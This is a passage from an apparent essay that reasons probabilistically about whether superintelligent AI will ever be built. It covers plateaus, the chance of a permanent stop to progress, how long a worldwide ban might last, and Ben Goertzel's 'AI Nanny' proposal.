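A permanent stop matters more after a long plateau, because the plateau lowers the estimate of d, the yearly chance of discovery. After twenty years without a discovery, the forecaster who began with easy, middling and hard cases gives a weight of 12 percent to the easy case (d = 10 percent), 49 percent to the middling case (1 percent) and 39 percent to the hard case (0.1 percent). The probability that discovery ever comes is then about 76 percent if the yearly chance of a permanent stop is 0.1 percent (0.12 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.91 + 0.39 × 0.5), and 39 percent if it is 1 percent.

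History is weak evidence about the yearly chance that progress stops permanently. People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years without a permanent stop. If the yearly chance were 5 percent, a run that long would have had less than a 2 percent chance of happening, so 5 percent is hard to believe. The run would have had a 44 percent chance if the yearly chance were 1 percent and a 92 percent chance if it were 0.1 percent, a difference too small to settle much. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to notice it.

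The chance that someone discovers how to build ASI and the chance that governments ban it may rise and fall together. A promising method would make discovery more likely and give governments a reason to impose a ban, so most of the risk of a ban might fall in the last few years before ASI. A quiet plateau would then be a poor guide to how likely either is.

Restraint also has to last. If a worldwide ban had a 1 percent chance each year of collapsing or being repealed, it would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting three centuries. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of failure would have to stay below 0.07 percent. Few laws or treaties have proved that durable, though some moral norms have lasted for centuries. A ban that failed would only have delayed ASI, and chips and brain science might have advanced in the meantime.

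The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI with powers of surveillance, designed either to prevent the singularity for ever or to delay it until people understood how to bring it about safely (Awret 2012, *Introduction*). Nobody could build it during a plateau below AGI, because it would itself be more intelligent than people. By the time anyone could, a method for building superhuman AI would already exist.
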